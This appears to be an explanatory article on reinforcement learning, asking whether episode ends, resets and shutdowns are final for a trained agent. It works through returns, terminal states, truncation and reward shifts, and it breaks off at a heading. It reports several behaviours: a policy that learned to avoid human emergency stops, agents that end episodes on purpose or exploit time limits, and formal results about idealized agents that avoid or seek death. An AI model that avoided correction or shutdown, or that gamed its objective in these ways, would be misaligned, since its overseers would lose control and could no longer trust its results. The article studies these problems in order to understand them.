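# Is every episode end already final for a reinforcement-learning agent?

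## What are the return, the terminal state and the reset?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its later actions bring more reward. Researchers have used these methods to train walking robots, chess programs and, more recently, chatbots. Training usually takes many separate runs, and after each one a script resets the environment to its starting state before the next begins.

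This routine raises the question of whether the end of a run differs from the permanent shutdown of an AI system in use. A system may go through millions of endings during training, and another run follows every one except the last. Whether that makes a difference depends on what exactly stops when a run stops, and reinforcement learning has fairly precise terms for that.

### A robot and a door

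A wheeled robot is in a corridor, three steps from a door it has to reach. The *agent* is the system that acts, here the robot's control program, and everything else is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, counts even a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, along with whatever computes the reward, because the agent cannot change them at will.

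At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation (the *state*) and picks an action, such as rolling forward, rolling back or staying put. Its *policy* is the rule that maps its observations to actions. One step later the environment gives the agent a new state and a *reward*. Suppose the designer sets the reward to 10 for the step that takes the robot through the door and 0 for every other step. An *episode* is one run from a start state to an end. The door is a *terminal state*, which means that no reward after it counts toward the score for the run.

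That score is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, and it is what training pushes the agent to maximize. For an episode that ends at step T, the return from step t is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ at 0.9, a robot that rolls straight to the door collects 0, 0 and 10, and its return from the start is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. A robot that dithers and takes five steps gets about 6.6.

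Without the discount, taking longer would not lower the return. In one of the chapter's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The robot never gets any better at escaping, because every escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes.

The discount factor γ can also be read as a constant probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). On this reading, an interaction with γ = 0.9 lasts about ten steps on average, so the objective already includes a chance of ending before any terminal state is specified.

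The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For a robot that always rolls straight ahead, the start is worth 8.1, the next tile 9, the tile before the door 10, and the door itself 0. The robot receives the reward of 10 for the step into the door, so that reward counts toward the value of the tile before it. The door is a terminal state, and a terminal state always has value zero because no reward follows it.

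Two episodes in a row look like this:

```
state    start -> tile 1 -> tile 2 -> DOOR   RESET   start -> tile 1 -> tile 2 -> DOOR
reward              0         0        10                       0         0        10
sum      |<------- first return -------->|           |<------- second return ------->|
```

The *reset* puts the environment back into a start state so that another episode can begin. It falls between the two sums, so under the standard definition the second episode's 10 adds nothing to the first sum. If the first sum continued through the reset, that 10 would add about 5.9 to it (five further factors of 0.9).

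Textbooks often treat the end of an episode instead as entry into an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. This lets one formula cover both runs that stop and runs that never do. The robot's rewards become 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, ..., and the total is the same. This doesn't quite match what happens in the laboratory, because an agent in an absorbing state could never start a second episode. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gets the same return without an absorbing state by having the last step lead straight back to the start and setting the discount to 0 on that transition, which cuts off the return in the objective without stopping the environment.

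It is also a bit loose to say that the agent "comes back" after a reset. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended, and Murphy notes that the agent will typically reinitialize its internal state too, so the robot starts its second run with no record of the first. The policy carries over, but the learning algorithm may have changed it in between.

### Stopping a run from outside

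Suppose the robot wanders for 200 steps without reaching the door, and the training script cuts it off just as it rolls from tile 1 onto tile 2. This is *truncation*, in which an episode is stopped from outside, usually at a time limit, before the task itself has ended. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a software library of training environments, distinguishes truncation from reaching a terminal state by whether the ending is part of the environment's definition. A robot that succeeds or falls over has reached a terminal state, while one stopped by an external time limit has not.

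The label matters because of *bootstrapping*, which means using the estimated value of the next state in the learning target for the present one. If the algorithm estimates the value of tile 2 as 10, the target for the robot's last step is its reward plus the discounted estimate, 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the programmer had marked the cut-off as terminal, the target would be the reward alone, 0, and the algorithm would learn that rolling towards the door is worthless. This was an easy mistake to make, since older versions of the library reported one "done" signal for both kinds of ending. The 10 estimates what the robot would have gone on to collect from tile 2, not what it will collect in the next episode.

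A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a race against the clock. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) treats the timeout as a true terminal state in this case, because the objective does not go beyond it. It recommends bootstrapping at the timeout when the limit is only there to give the agent more varied experience.

Mislabelling the end of an episode can change behaviour a good deal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could hit an emergency stop while a policy was running, and the researchers then fine-tuned the policy on the results. When they treated each stop as terminal, the policy learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even though the reward for interventions was zero, because ending early removed all the reward the policy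 could still have received. The researchers switched to treating the stops as truncations.

### The two arguments

One argument that episode ends are not final is that a reset follows each one. The robot has reached the door ten thousand times, and each time another run began a moment later, so nothing in its training resembles a permanent ending. On this view, whatever it has learned about endings concerns interruptions, and tells us little about how it would treat a shutdown that nobody means to reverse.

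The opposing argument is that the reset lies outside the return, which is the quantity that training pushes up. At any moment in a run, the return includes no reward from after the robot reaches the door, so it would be the same whatever happened next. As far as the return is concerned, each end is already permanent. The learning algorithm needs the reset because it learns from many runs, but the reset doesn't change what counts as doing well within one.

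*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis by Sultan Majeed, contains an argument related to the reset argument. It considers an agent that people sometimes stop for repairs or updates and later switch on again. Such an agent can infer from its history that its experience has gaps, much as a person can after a coma. It cannot learn about death that way because it only experiences suspensions, and the thesis concludes that safe design needs agents able to reason about permanent termination. But these suspensions are pauses in a single unending interaction, so later reward still counts. Reward after an episode end does not count toward that episode's return, so the suspended agent's case does not settle the robot's.

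The opposing argument has some formal backing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for an idealized agent as the point after which it sees and does nothing more. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximizes value, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever, which is again the absorbing state. But these agents have a single lifetime with no resets, so the proof does not by itself show that the end of a training episode is death in this sense.

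Work on shutdown also uses terminal states. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which shutting down is an action that leads to a terminal state, where the agent can only remain shut down. Formally, a permanent shutdown and the robot's arrival at the door are therefore the same kind of event, though they may not have much else in common.

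### Four senses of "final"

A good part of the disagreement hangs on the word "final", which can mean at least four things here.

An ending is *final for the return* when no later reward counts toward the return. The door is final in this sense, and so is every terminal state, by definition.

An episode's end is *final for the environment* when the environment cannot be restored. Suppose the robot misses the door and rolls down a flight of stairs that it cannot climb. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that train without resets, calls it "absorption" when an agent enters a state from which no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the start. This is looser than the absorbing state above, because the robot can still move around at the foot of the stairs and any reward there still counts. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident, a robot that is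 never reset has about a 37% chance of being intact after 1,000 steps, and less than 1% after 5,000. With a reset every 100 steps, the chance of an accident within any one episode stays just under 10%.

An outsider can sometimes undo what the agent cannot. In the experiments of *Leave no Trace* (2017), a simulated cheetah could jump off a cliff and a simulated pusher could knock its puck out of the workspace. Neither event ended the episode, and the agent stayed stuck until it called for a hard reset, an outside intervention that restores the start state. Hard resets are often impractical outside simulation, so the assumption that the environment can always be reset is safer for a simulator than for a real corridor with stairs.

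An ending is *final for learning* when the learner gets no more data and makes no more updates. The end of an episode in mid-training is not final in this sense, because the learner still uses the finished run as data. The end of the last training episode is final for learning, even if the robot keeps reaching doors for ten years with a frozen policy.

Lastly, an ending is *final for the system* when the system itself is gone. For a neural network, this means the loss of its weights, the numbers that determine its policy, so deleting the only copy is final in this sense but switching the robot off for the night is not.

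A shutdown need not be final in any of these senses. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a robot that collects empty cans and has to shut down when its battery runs flat. It receives a reward of −3, somebody rescues and recharges it, and the run continues, with every later can still counting towards the return. When an ordinary training episode ends, no later reward counts towards its return, as opponents of the reset argument say, but the environment, the learner and the weights normally survive, as its defenders say. The two sides still disagree about which of these facts shapes the trained agent's behaviour.

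## Does reward after the end of an episode count for nothing?

For the standard return the answer is yes, and the proof is short. The return from any step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after it:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Without a stopping point, this recursion would include rewards from every later step. Murphy stops it by defining the return as 0 from termination onwards. The robot's step into the door then has a return of 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, which includes no reward from after the door.

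The claim is partly a stipulation. It helps to compare two ways of writing the same task, one in which the world stops at the end of the episode and one in which it carries on.

### A chain of three states

White uses a chain of three states, s1, s2 and s3. The agent starts in s1 and can move left or right, and every step has a reward of −1. Moving right from s3 ends the episode and returns the agent to s1. White leaves the discount at 1, but 0.9 is more convenient here because it keeps every total finite.

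In the absorbing-state version, moving right from s3 leads to a fourth, absorbing state. In White's own version it leads straight back to s1, with a discount of 0 on that one transition. For this to work, the discount has to be able to differ from one transition to the next, so the weight on a reward becomes the product of all the discounts on the way to it:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} R_{t+3} + \dots$$

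Once a product contains a zero it stays zero, so the weight is 0 for every reward in the next episode and in all the episodes after that. For an agent that always moves right, the sums look like this:

```
                          first episode        second episode
step                      1     2     3     |  4     5     6    ...   total

absorbing state  reward  -1    -1    -1     |  0     0     0
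                 weight   1    0.90  0.81   | 0.73  0.66  0.59        -2.71

zero discount    reward  -1    -1    -1     | -1    -1    -1
                 weight   1    0.90  0.81   |  0     0     0          -2.71

ordinary reset   reward  -1    -1    -1     | -1    -1    -1
                 weight   1    0.90  0.81   | 0.73  0.66  0.59       -10
```

Every later term in the return is zero, either because an absorbing state gives zero reward or because a zero discount gives later rewards zero weight. The two returns are therefore equal under this policy and any other. The values of s1, s2 and s3 are −2.71, −1.9 and −1.

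The bottom pair of rows treats the reset as one more transition with the usual discount of 0.9. Now the agent pays 1 per step forever, and the total is −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10. This is the value of every state, and it doesn't depend on the policy, because no policy can make the steps stop costing 1. Starting from s1:

| What the agent does | Return if the end is final | Return if the reset is an ordinary transition |
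|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the end | −2.71 | −10 |
| Goes back to s1 once on the way | −4.10 | −10 |
| Moves between s1 and s2 forever | −10 | −10 |

The goal was worth reaching only because the penalties stopped there. If they resume after the reset and still count, the agent has no reason to go right. So anyone who trains an agent with a penalty per step is relying on the end being final for the return, even if they don't think of it that way.

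The chain is an extreme case because every reward in it is the same. The robot in the corridor gets 10 at the door. If its return also counted rewards after each reset, it would do best to reach the door as often as possible. Going straight there would be worth about 29.9 from the start, and taking five steps would be worth about 16.0. When the end is final, the values are about 8.1 and 6.6. Going straight to the door is best in both cases, so someone who watched the robot do that could not tell which objective it had been trained on.

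### What the learning algorithm receives

The same zero appears in the learning target. Temporal-difference learning, a standard bootstrapping method, corrects the estimate for a state after each step according to how far it is from the target. When the agent moves right from s3, the next state is s1 and the discount is 0, so the error is

$$\delta = -1 + 0 \times \hat v(s_1) - \hat v(s_3) = -1 - \hat v(s_3)$$

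where the hats mark estimates. The estimate for s1 could be −2.71 or a million, and the target for s3 would still be −1. Suppose the designer moved the start of every later episode to some new state full of reward. That wouldn't change the target either. The value of s2 in turn depends on s3, and for an agent that always moves right the value of s1 depends on s2, so none of the three picks up anything from the next episode.

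The next episode could also affect earlier estimates through an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recently visited states. Many algorithms keep one so that a surprise now can also correct the estimates for states from several steps ago. Without a break at the reset, a surprise early in the second episode would change the estimates for states visited in the first. The algorithm multiplies the trace by the discount at every step, so White's discount of zero clears it at the boundary, and the new trace starts with s1 alone. Programmers who handle episodes separately usually clear the trace with an extra line of code, which White describes as error-prone.

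The estimate for s3 can still change during the second episode, since the agent will probably visit s3 again. That visit would give it more data about the same quantity, the cost from s3 to the end of one episode.

### Where the zero has to go

It matters that the zero discount belongs to a transition and not to a state. If the designer attached it to s1 instead, every arrival in s1 would cut off the return. Moving right from s3 would correctly be worth −1, but so would moving left from s2, which takes the agent further from the goal. That left move should be worth −3.44 if the agent then goes straight to the end, compared with −1.9 for moving right from s2. With the misplaced zero, a return-maximizing agent would keep moving left from s2 into s1 and never finish.

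White gets this behaviour in a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger from one platform and deliver them to another. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turns add a small penalty that doubles with the passenger aboard. When White attached the zero discount to the state of being at the pickup platform with the passenger in the car, the taxi collected the passenger, drove off, turned round and came back, over and over. Each return to the platform cut off the remaining penalties, so looping scored better than delivering the passenger.

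A second run of the taxi simulation comes close to directly testing the claim that reward after a zero discount counts for nothing. White set the discount at the pickup itself to zero. The simulation continued, and the taxi still had to deliver the passenger and take a penalty for every turn, but the return from before the pickup no longer included those later penalties. The resulting policy approached the platform by the route with the smallest turn penalties and then had to make more left turns with the passenger aboard, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup instead of 0, the policy approached from a better direction and the total was −7.7. White computed these policies directly rather than training them by trial and error, so the difference comes from the objective and not from unlucky learning.

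Designers who prefer to attach discounts to states can still get the right answer by adding states. White proves that any task with transition-based discounts has an equivalent with state-based discounts. In the equivalent task, each transition passes through its own added state, which carries the discount, and the original states keep their values. The general construction is clumsy because it would expand the three-state chain to 21 states, but this chain needs only one extra state, between s3 and s1.

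### When the end signal goes missing

Ordinary training code counts reward after an episode as zero only when the environment signals that the episode has ended. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes an experiment that hid this signal but kept the resets. The researchers trained an agent to play Catch, a game in which a paddle has to be under a falling ball when it lands. They used A2C, a common algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. The agent scored 0.996 on a normalized scale with the signal and 0.0007 without it. When the researchers supplied an artificial end signal every 29 steps, the score rose to 0.992.

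The game was physically reset in all three conditions, so resets alone did not prevent this agent's collapse. But the collapse is probably a failure of learning rather than a change in the best policy. The paddle cannot speed up or delay the ball, so the best moves for one ball should stay best when later balls count too. In the chain, by contrast, the agent controls when the reset comes, so counting later reward does change the task. The Catch result also comes from only one configuration of one algorithm. It is good evidence that the end signal can matter a great deal in practice, but weaker evidence about objectives.

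### A world that stops sending observations

The chain and the taxi are episodic tasks, and someone chose where their episodes end. Martin and colleagues get a similar result without any episodes. In their Theorem 5, they prove that death is equivalent to a zero-reward state for agents like AIXI, an idealized reinforcement-learning agent that no computer could run exactly. Roughly, AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights based on what it observes, and always chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

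Some of these programs stop producing output, for example by hanging after a thousand steps of observations. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and its predictions are therefore *semimeasures*. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. For example, after some action the agent might have a 0.6 probability of seeing a green light and a 0.3 probability of seeing a red one, with the remaining 0.1 not assigned to any observation.

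Martin and colleagues interpret this missing tenth as the probability that the agent dies, because a policy in this setting maps histories to actions, and each history it can take as input ends in an observation. If no observation arrives, the policy has no input and there is no next action.

The theorem states that any policy has the same value in two worlds. In the first, observations stop with probability 0.1, as above. In the second, a new "death" observation arrives with that probability instead, carries a reward of 0, and then repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The value is a sum over possible histories, with each discounted reward multiplied by the probability of the history that leads to it. Histories without the death observation have the same rewards and probabilities in both worlds. The second world adds histories that end in the death observation, but their last reward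 is 0, so the terms they add are all 0, as in the chain.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of an agent with two actions. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-in-two chance that the world stops before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, its chance of survival also halves at each step, so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...), which is 2/3. Adding a death state with zero reward would only add zeros to the sums that broke off, so the value would still be 2/3.

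Martin and colleagues point out that death has a value of 0 in a model built from semimeasures, even though the zero isn't written down anywhere, and that an agent doesn't need an explicit representation of death to act as if it had one. Whether the agent then avoids death or seeks it depends on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. They also warn that the computable agents people build may behave differently from these ideal ones.

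Hutter co-wrote both papers, but in the later one he and Wyeth are more doubtful about calling the missing probability death. They know of no strong arguments that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops making predictions may just be a bad predictor of a world that continues. They suggest treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and valuing each policy by the worst continuation that its missing probability allows.

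If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is zeros forever, and the value is the same as before. In the two-action example, however, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 then has value 4/3, which is now better than the safe policy's 1. So the same gap in the predictions can favour opposite actions, depending on whether it represents an ending or ignorance. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5, which only equates two descriptions of an ending and doesn't establish that any particular gap is an ending.

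### How much the proofs cover

All of this is about whether an ending is final for the return. It can't establish that the ending is final for the environment, because in White's version the environment continues, with the agent back in s1 one step later. It also isn't evidence about the learner or the weights.

The proofs also depend on the form of the objective. Adding endless zeros doesn't change a sum, but it can change the result when rewards are combined in other ways. If the goal is to maximize the smallest reward in an episode, an episode with rewards of 5, 3 and 4 should score 3, but ending it with a zero-reward absorbing state would lower the score to 0. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) handles such cases by making termination a separate condition that stops the process generating rewards, so no filler value is needed. Reward after the end still counts for nothing there, but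 a zero-reward absorbing state would be the wrong way to represent this.

Even for a discounted sum, setting the discount to 0 on the transition from s3 to s1 is the designer's choice. The three states and the moves between them don't require it, and White's formalism deliberately keeps the description of the environment separate from that of the task. With the same simulator and the same resets, one designer could make the episode's end final and another could make it an ordinary transition. The reset doesn't determine which choice is right, and some objectives in real use continue through it.

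Where the zero is in place, however, the result holds even if one episode affects the next. Suppose the robot could break the door as it went through, so that no later run could ever open it. That would ruin every later episode, but the return for the present one would still be 8.1.

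## How does a final ending change what an agent does?

The robot that breaks the door on its way out gets the same return as if it had left the door intact. Finality alone gives an agent no reason to hurry towards an ending or delay it.

The convention for terminal states has two parts. Nothing the agent did can affect what happens after the end, and the reward after the end is zero. A designer could keep the first part and drop the second, for example by giving the absorbing state a reward of −5 at every step, whatever the agent had done before. The agent would still have no influence over anything after the end, but it would now have a reason to avoid the end.

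### What the zero competes with

Suppose an agent can stop now or carry on for ten more steps, with no discounting. Stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is worth 10 if each step brings a reward of 1, and −10 if each step brings −1. The agent does better to carry on in the first case and to stop in the second, even though the ending is equally final in both.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, includes almost exactly this choice. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode early. In one version every reward is +1, so the best policy is to stay out of the third state. In the other every reward is −1, so the best policy is to go there at once. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards short or long episodes will do well on one version and badly on the other.

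### Adding a constant to every reward

Now let a designer add the same number c to every reward before the end and leave the zero after it alone. If N steps remain, the undiscounted return becomes

$$G'_t = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (R_{t+k} + c) = G_t + cN$$

Adding a constant c to every reward changes a policy's value by c times the expected number of remaining steps, so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. With a discount factor γ < 1, the change is c times the expected value of (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), where N is the number of remaining steps. This fraction still grows with N but never exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

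For the robot in the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and 10 for going through the door, the values from the start are:

| What the robot does | No bonus | +1 per step | +2 per step | +2 per step, also after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the door | 8.1 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 28.1 |
| Takes five steps | 6.6 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 26.6 |
| Never goes through | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

A bonus of 1 per step doesn't change the best policy, but a bonus of 2 reverses the whole ranking, making it best for the robot to stay in the corridor forever. In the last column, the absorbing state also gives the bonus, so every policy gains 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and the original ranking returns.

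The ranking of policies also stays the same if all runs from a given state have the same length, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out, because then every policy gains the same amount. Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal don't have this property. If the designer of such a task changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, the best policy changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it.

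Adding a constant to every reward can change whether ending an episode is worthwhile, which causes trouble when the reward is learned from human judgments. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function whose total over each clip would explain their choices. If the clips are equally long, the constant changes both totals by the same amount, so the comparisons cannot reveal it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds the same gap in a related method. One remedy it gives is to add a zero-reward absorbing state after termination, which gives the other rewards a fixed reference point.

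### Centering the rewards

Some algorithms use *reward centering*, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. This keeps value estimates close to zero and can speed up learning. In a task that never ends, centering doesn't affect which policy is best, because every policy's value shifts by the same amount. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that centering can change the best policy when episodes end, and they propose a correction.

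White's three-state chain shows the problem in its purest form. Every reward there is −1, so the average is −1, and subtracting it turns every reward into 0. The agent then has no reason to finish:

| From s1, with γ = 0.9 | Original | Centered | Centered, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the end | −2.71 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Goes back to s1 once on the way | −4.10 | 0 | 5.90 |
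| Never finishes | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The correction gives the terminal state a value of −b/(1 − γ), where b is the estimated average reward. In the chain, this value is 10. It is the sum of all the shifts the agent would have received by staying in the absorbing state, so the value of every policy rises by exactly 10.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the formula divides by zero, so De Asis and colleagues give a second form that subtracts (1 − γ)b from each ordinary reward and sets the terminal value to −b. At γ = 1, this form leaves the ordinary rewards unchanged and adds −b to the return of every policy that finishes.

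In experiments on a 10-by-10 grid, corrected centering learned significantly faster than the uncentered algorithm when each step gave a reward of −1. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the two performed about equally. These results concern learning speed, while the claim that the correction preserves the best policy rests on the proof.

### Ideal agents that avoid death or seek it

Martin and colleagues work out what their equivalence between death and a zero-reward state implies for the behaviour of AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. They assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

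Their Theorem 7 adds the assumption that rewards are never negative. AIμ then avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and the action with a non-zero value must be worth more. Theorem 8 assumes instead that all rewards are negative. Every action that leaves a chance of survival is then worth less than 0, so AIμ takes a certainly fatal action if one is available.

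Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues find this surprising, because adding a constant to the rewards normally leaves an ideal agent's choices unchanged. The choices can change here because, as in the robot's table, death still has a value of zero after the designer shifts everything else.

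Theorem 7 covers only certain death, not self-preservation in general, and AIμ may still accept a large risk of dying. In Wyeth and Hutter's two-action example, the safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the other has an even chance of ending the world before giving its reward. If the risky action's reward were 4, always choosing it would have a value of 4/3, compared with 1 for always choosing the safe action.

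Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn, and it only collects data from moments it has survived. The same paper proves that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero even in an environment where those actions could kill it.

The switch from avoiding death to seeking it also depends on treating missing probability as death, which Wyeth and Hutter question. If the agent treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst, that worst case moves along with the other rewards. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in their original example gives:

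| How the agent treats missing probability | Rewards | Always the safe action | Always the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| As death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| As death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| As ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| As ignorance | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

The shift reverses the choice in the first pair of rows but not the second. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, so this is an alternative to the death interpretation but doesn't refute it.

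### Trained agents that end their episodes early

The same effect appears in trained agents. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gets 0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty.

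Once an agent has earned most of the achievements, little reward is left. An agent at full health must lose health before it can earn reward for regaining it, and discounting makes the later gain worth slightly less than the earlier loss. Of 10,000 test episodes, 69% ended in lava. Just before the agent stepped in, its value estimate was below zero 72% of the time, and it was nearly out of food, water or energy 99% of the time. Stepping into lava carried no penalty and spared the agent the health it would have lost by starving.

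The remaining 28% of these deaths fit the explanation less well. Some may have been accidents, or cases where the value estimate was slightly off. But Naderi and colleagues also trained a second agent, for which death was equally final and carried an extra penalty of 2. That agent stopped ending its episodes this way and did much better on the two hardest achievements. The comparison is based on one training run for each agent, though the difference in behaviour is large.

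The penalty gives the agent a reason to delay dying because future losses are discounted. At γ = 0.99, losing 2 once is equivalent to losing about 0.02 at every step forever, so each step of delay slightly reduces the discounted loss. Without discounting, an agent that was bound to die eventually would lose 2 under every policy, so the penalty would give it no reason to wait.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, ending each episode when the pendulum fell. With the usual positive rewards and a value of zero after the end, one algorithm reached an average score of about 8,660. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive, the score fell to 36 because the policy kept repeating the same failure.

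A real robot did much the same. It hung from a bar and had to swing, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than one ampere. Its rewards were all negative and the value after the end was set to zero, as is standard, so it learned to reach the failure state as fast as possible.

Kobayashi treats this as a learning error, in which the zero overestimates the true value of what would follow a failure. Kobayashi also says that subtracting 10 should leave the best policy unchanged, citing a theorem on reward shaping. That theorem covers extra rewards computed from a function of the state, called a potential. In episodic tasks, the standard way to keep the best policy unchanged is to set the potential to zero at terminal states. A constant shift meets this condition only with a correction at the end, like the one De Asis and colleagues add. Without it, subtracting 10 changes the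 task, and a policy that fails quickly may be a good solution to the new one. So the problem is probably less the learning algorithm than an unintended change to the objective.

Kobayashi's remedy is to set the value after an end deliberately low, which brought the pendulum score with negative rewards back up to about 8,130. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) similarly recommends lowering the terminal value when rewards are positive, to keep the agent away from the end, and raising it when they are negative, to bring the agent there sooner. Both recommendations adjust the zero assigned after an end, but the end remains final.

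Even a reward meant to keep an agent safe can give it a reason to end the episode. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), a signal intended to work like fear was always slightly negative, so it acted as a small penalty for staying alive and made it optimal to end the game.

The opposite failure occurs in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for resembling a demonstrator. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents whose imitation reward was always positive never learned the task, and their episodes ran to the time limit in every environment. Agents with negative rewards did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment where episodes could also end in other ways, their episodes were shorter but they succeeded less often.

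### Disregard for what comes after

All these effects come from assigning zero value to whatever follows the end. The other half of the convention, that nothing the agent did can matter after the end, also affects behaviour. This is easiest to see when every episode has the same length.

Pardo and colleagues call their smallest example the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave and gets a reward of −1 at every step. The episode lasts a fixed number of steps, say ten. Jumping at once gives a total of 1 − 9, or −8, while always staying in A gives 0. The best policy is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1.

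Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change the best policy here, because every policy would gain ten times that constant. The agent benefits from the jump only because the penalties in B come after the end and don't count. If the return continued past the tenth step, with γ at 0.9, the same jump would be worth 1 − 9 = −8, and the best policy would be never to jump.

To time the jump, the agent also has to know how many steps remain. Without this information, the best it can do in ten steps is to stay in A. Pardo and colleagues therefore give some of their agents the remaining time as an extra input.

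One of these agents controlled the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With episodes of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gained a little extra distance, and the hopper would have fallen over only after the episode ended, when the fall could no longer affect the return. An agent without the extra input did not learn the dive. When trained without discounting, it learned to stand still and collect the small bonus the hopper gets at every step for staying upright, again because of the zero.

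An approaching end can also make a risk more worth taking. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, a car waits in a slow queue and gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, there is no discounting, and an overtaking attempt that neither succeeds nor crashes leaves it where it was. With one step left, overtaking is worth 0.8 and staying 0.5. With two steps left, staying is slightly better, at 0.9 against 0.88, because a crash on the first step would take away the chance to reach the exit on the second. On the last step, a crash has no later reward to take away. Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to the remaining time.

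None of this depends on whether a reset follows. To train a hopper that could keep going, Pardo and colleagues still reset the simulation after short training runs, but they bootstrapped from the last state of each run. The resulting agent could hop for at least a million steps, although its training runs lasted only 200.

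## Which objectives do count what happens after a reset?

When the robot rolls through the door, the return stops and the training script puts the robot back at the start of the corridor. These usually happen together, so it is easy to take them for a single event. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, point out that they are independent and that each can happen alone. That gives four combinations:

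| | The environment resets | The environment carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The return stops | Ordinary termination, such as the robot reaching the door | Atari training that treats a lost life as the end |
| The return continues | A time limit with bootstrapping | A continuing task, such as managing a shop's stock |

In the top row, later reward doesn't count, whether or not a reset follows. In the bottom-left cell, a return can continue past a reset in two ways. It can include the reward the agent would have earned if nobody had stopped it, or the reward the agent earns in the next episode. Only the second counts what happens after the reset.

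### Lost lives in Atari games

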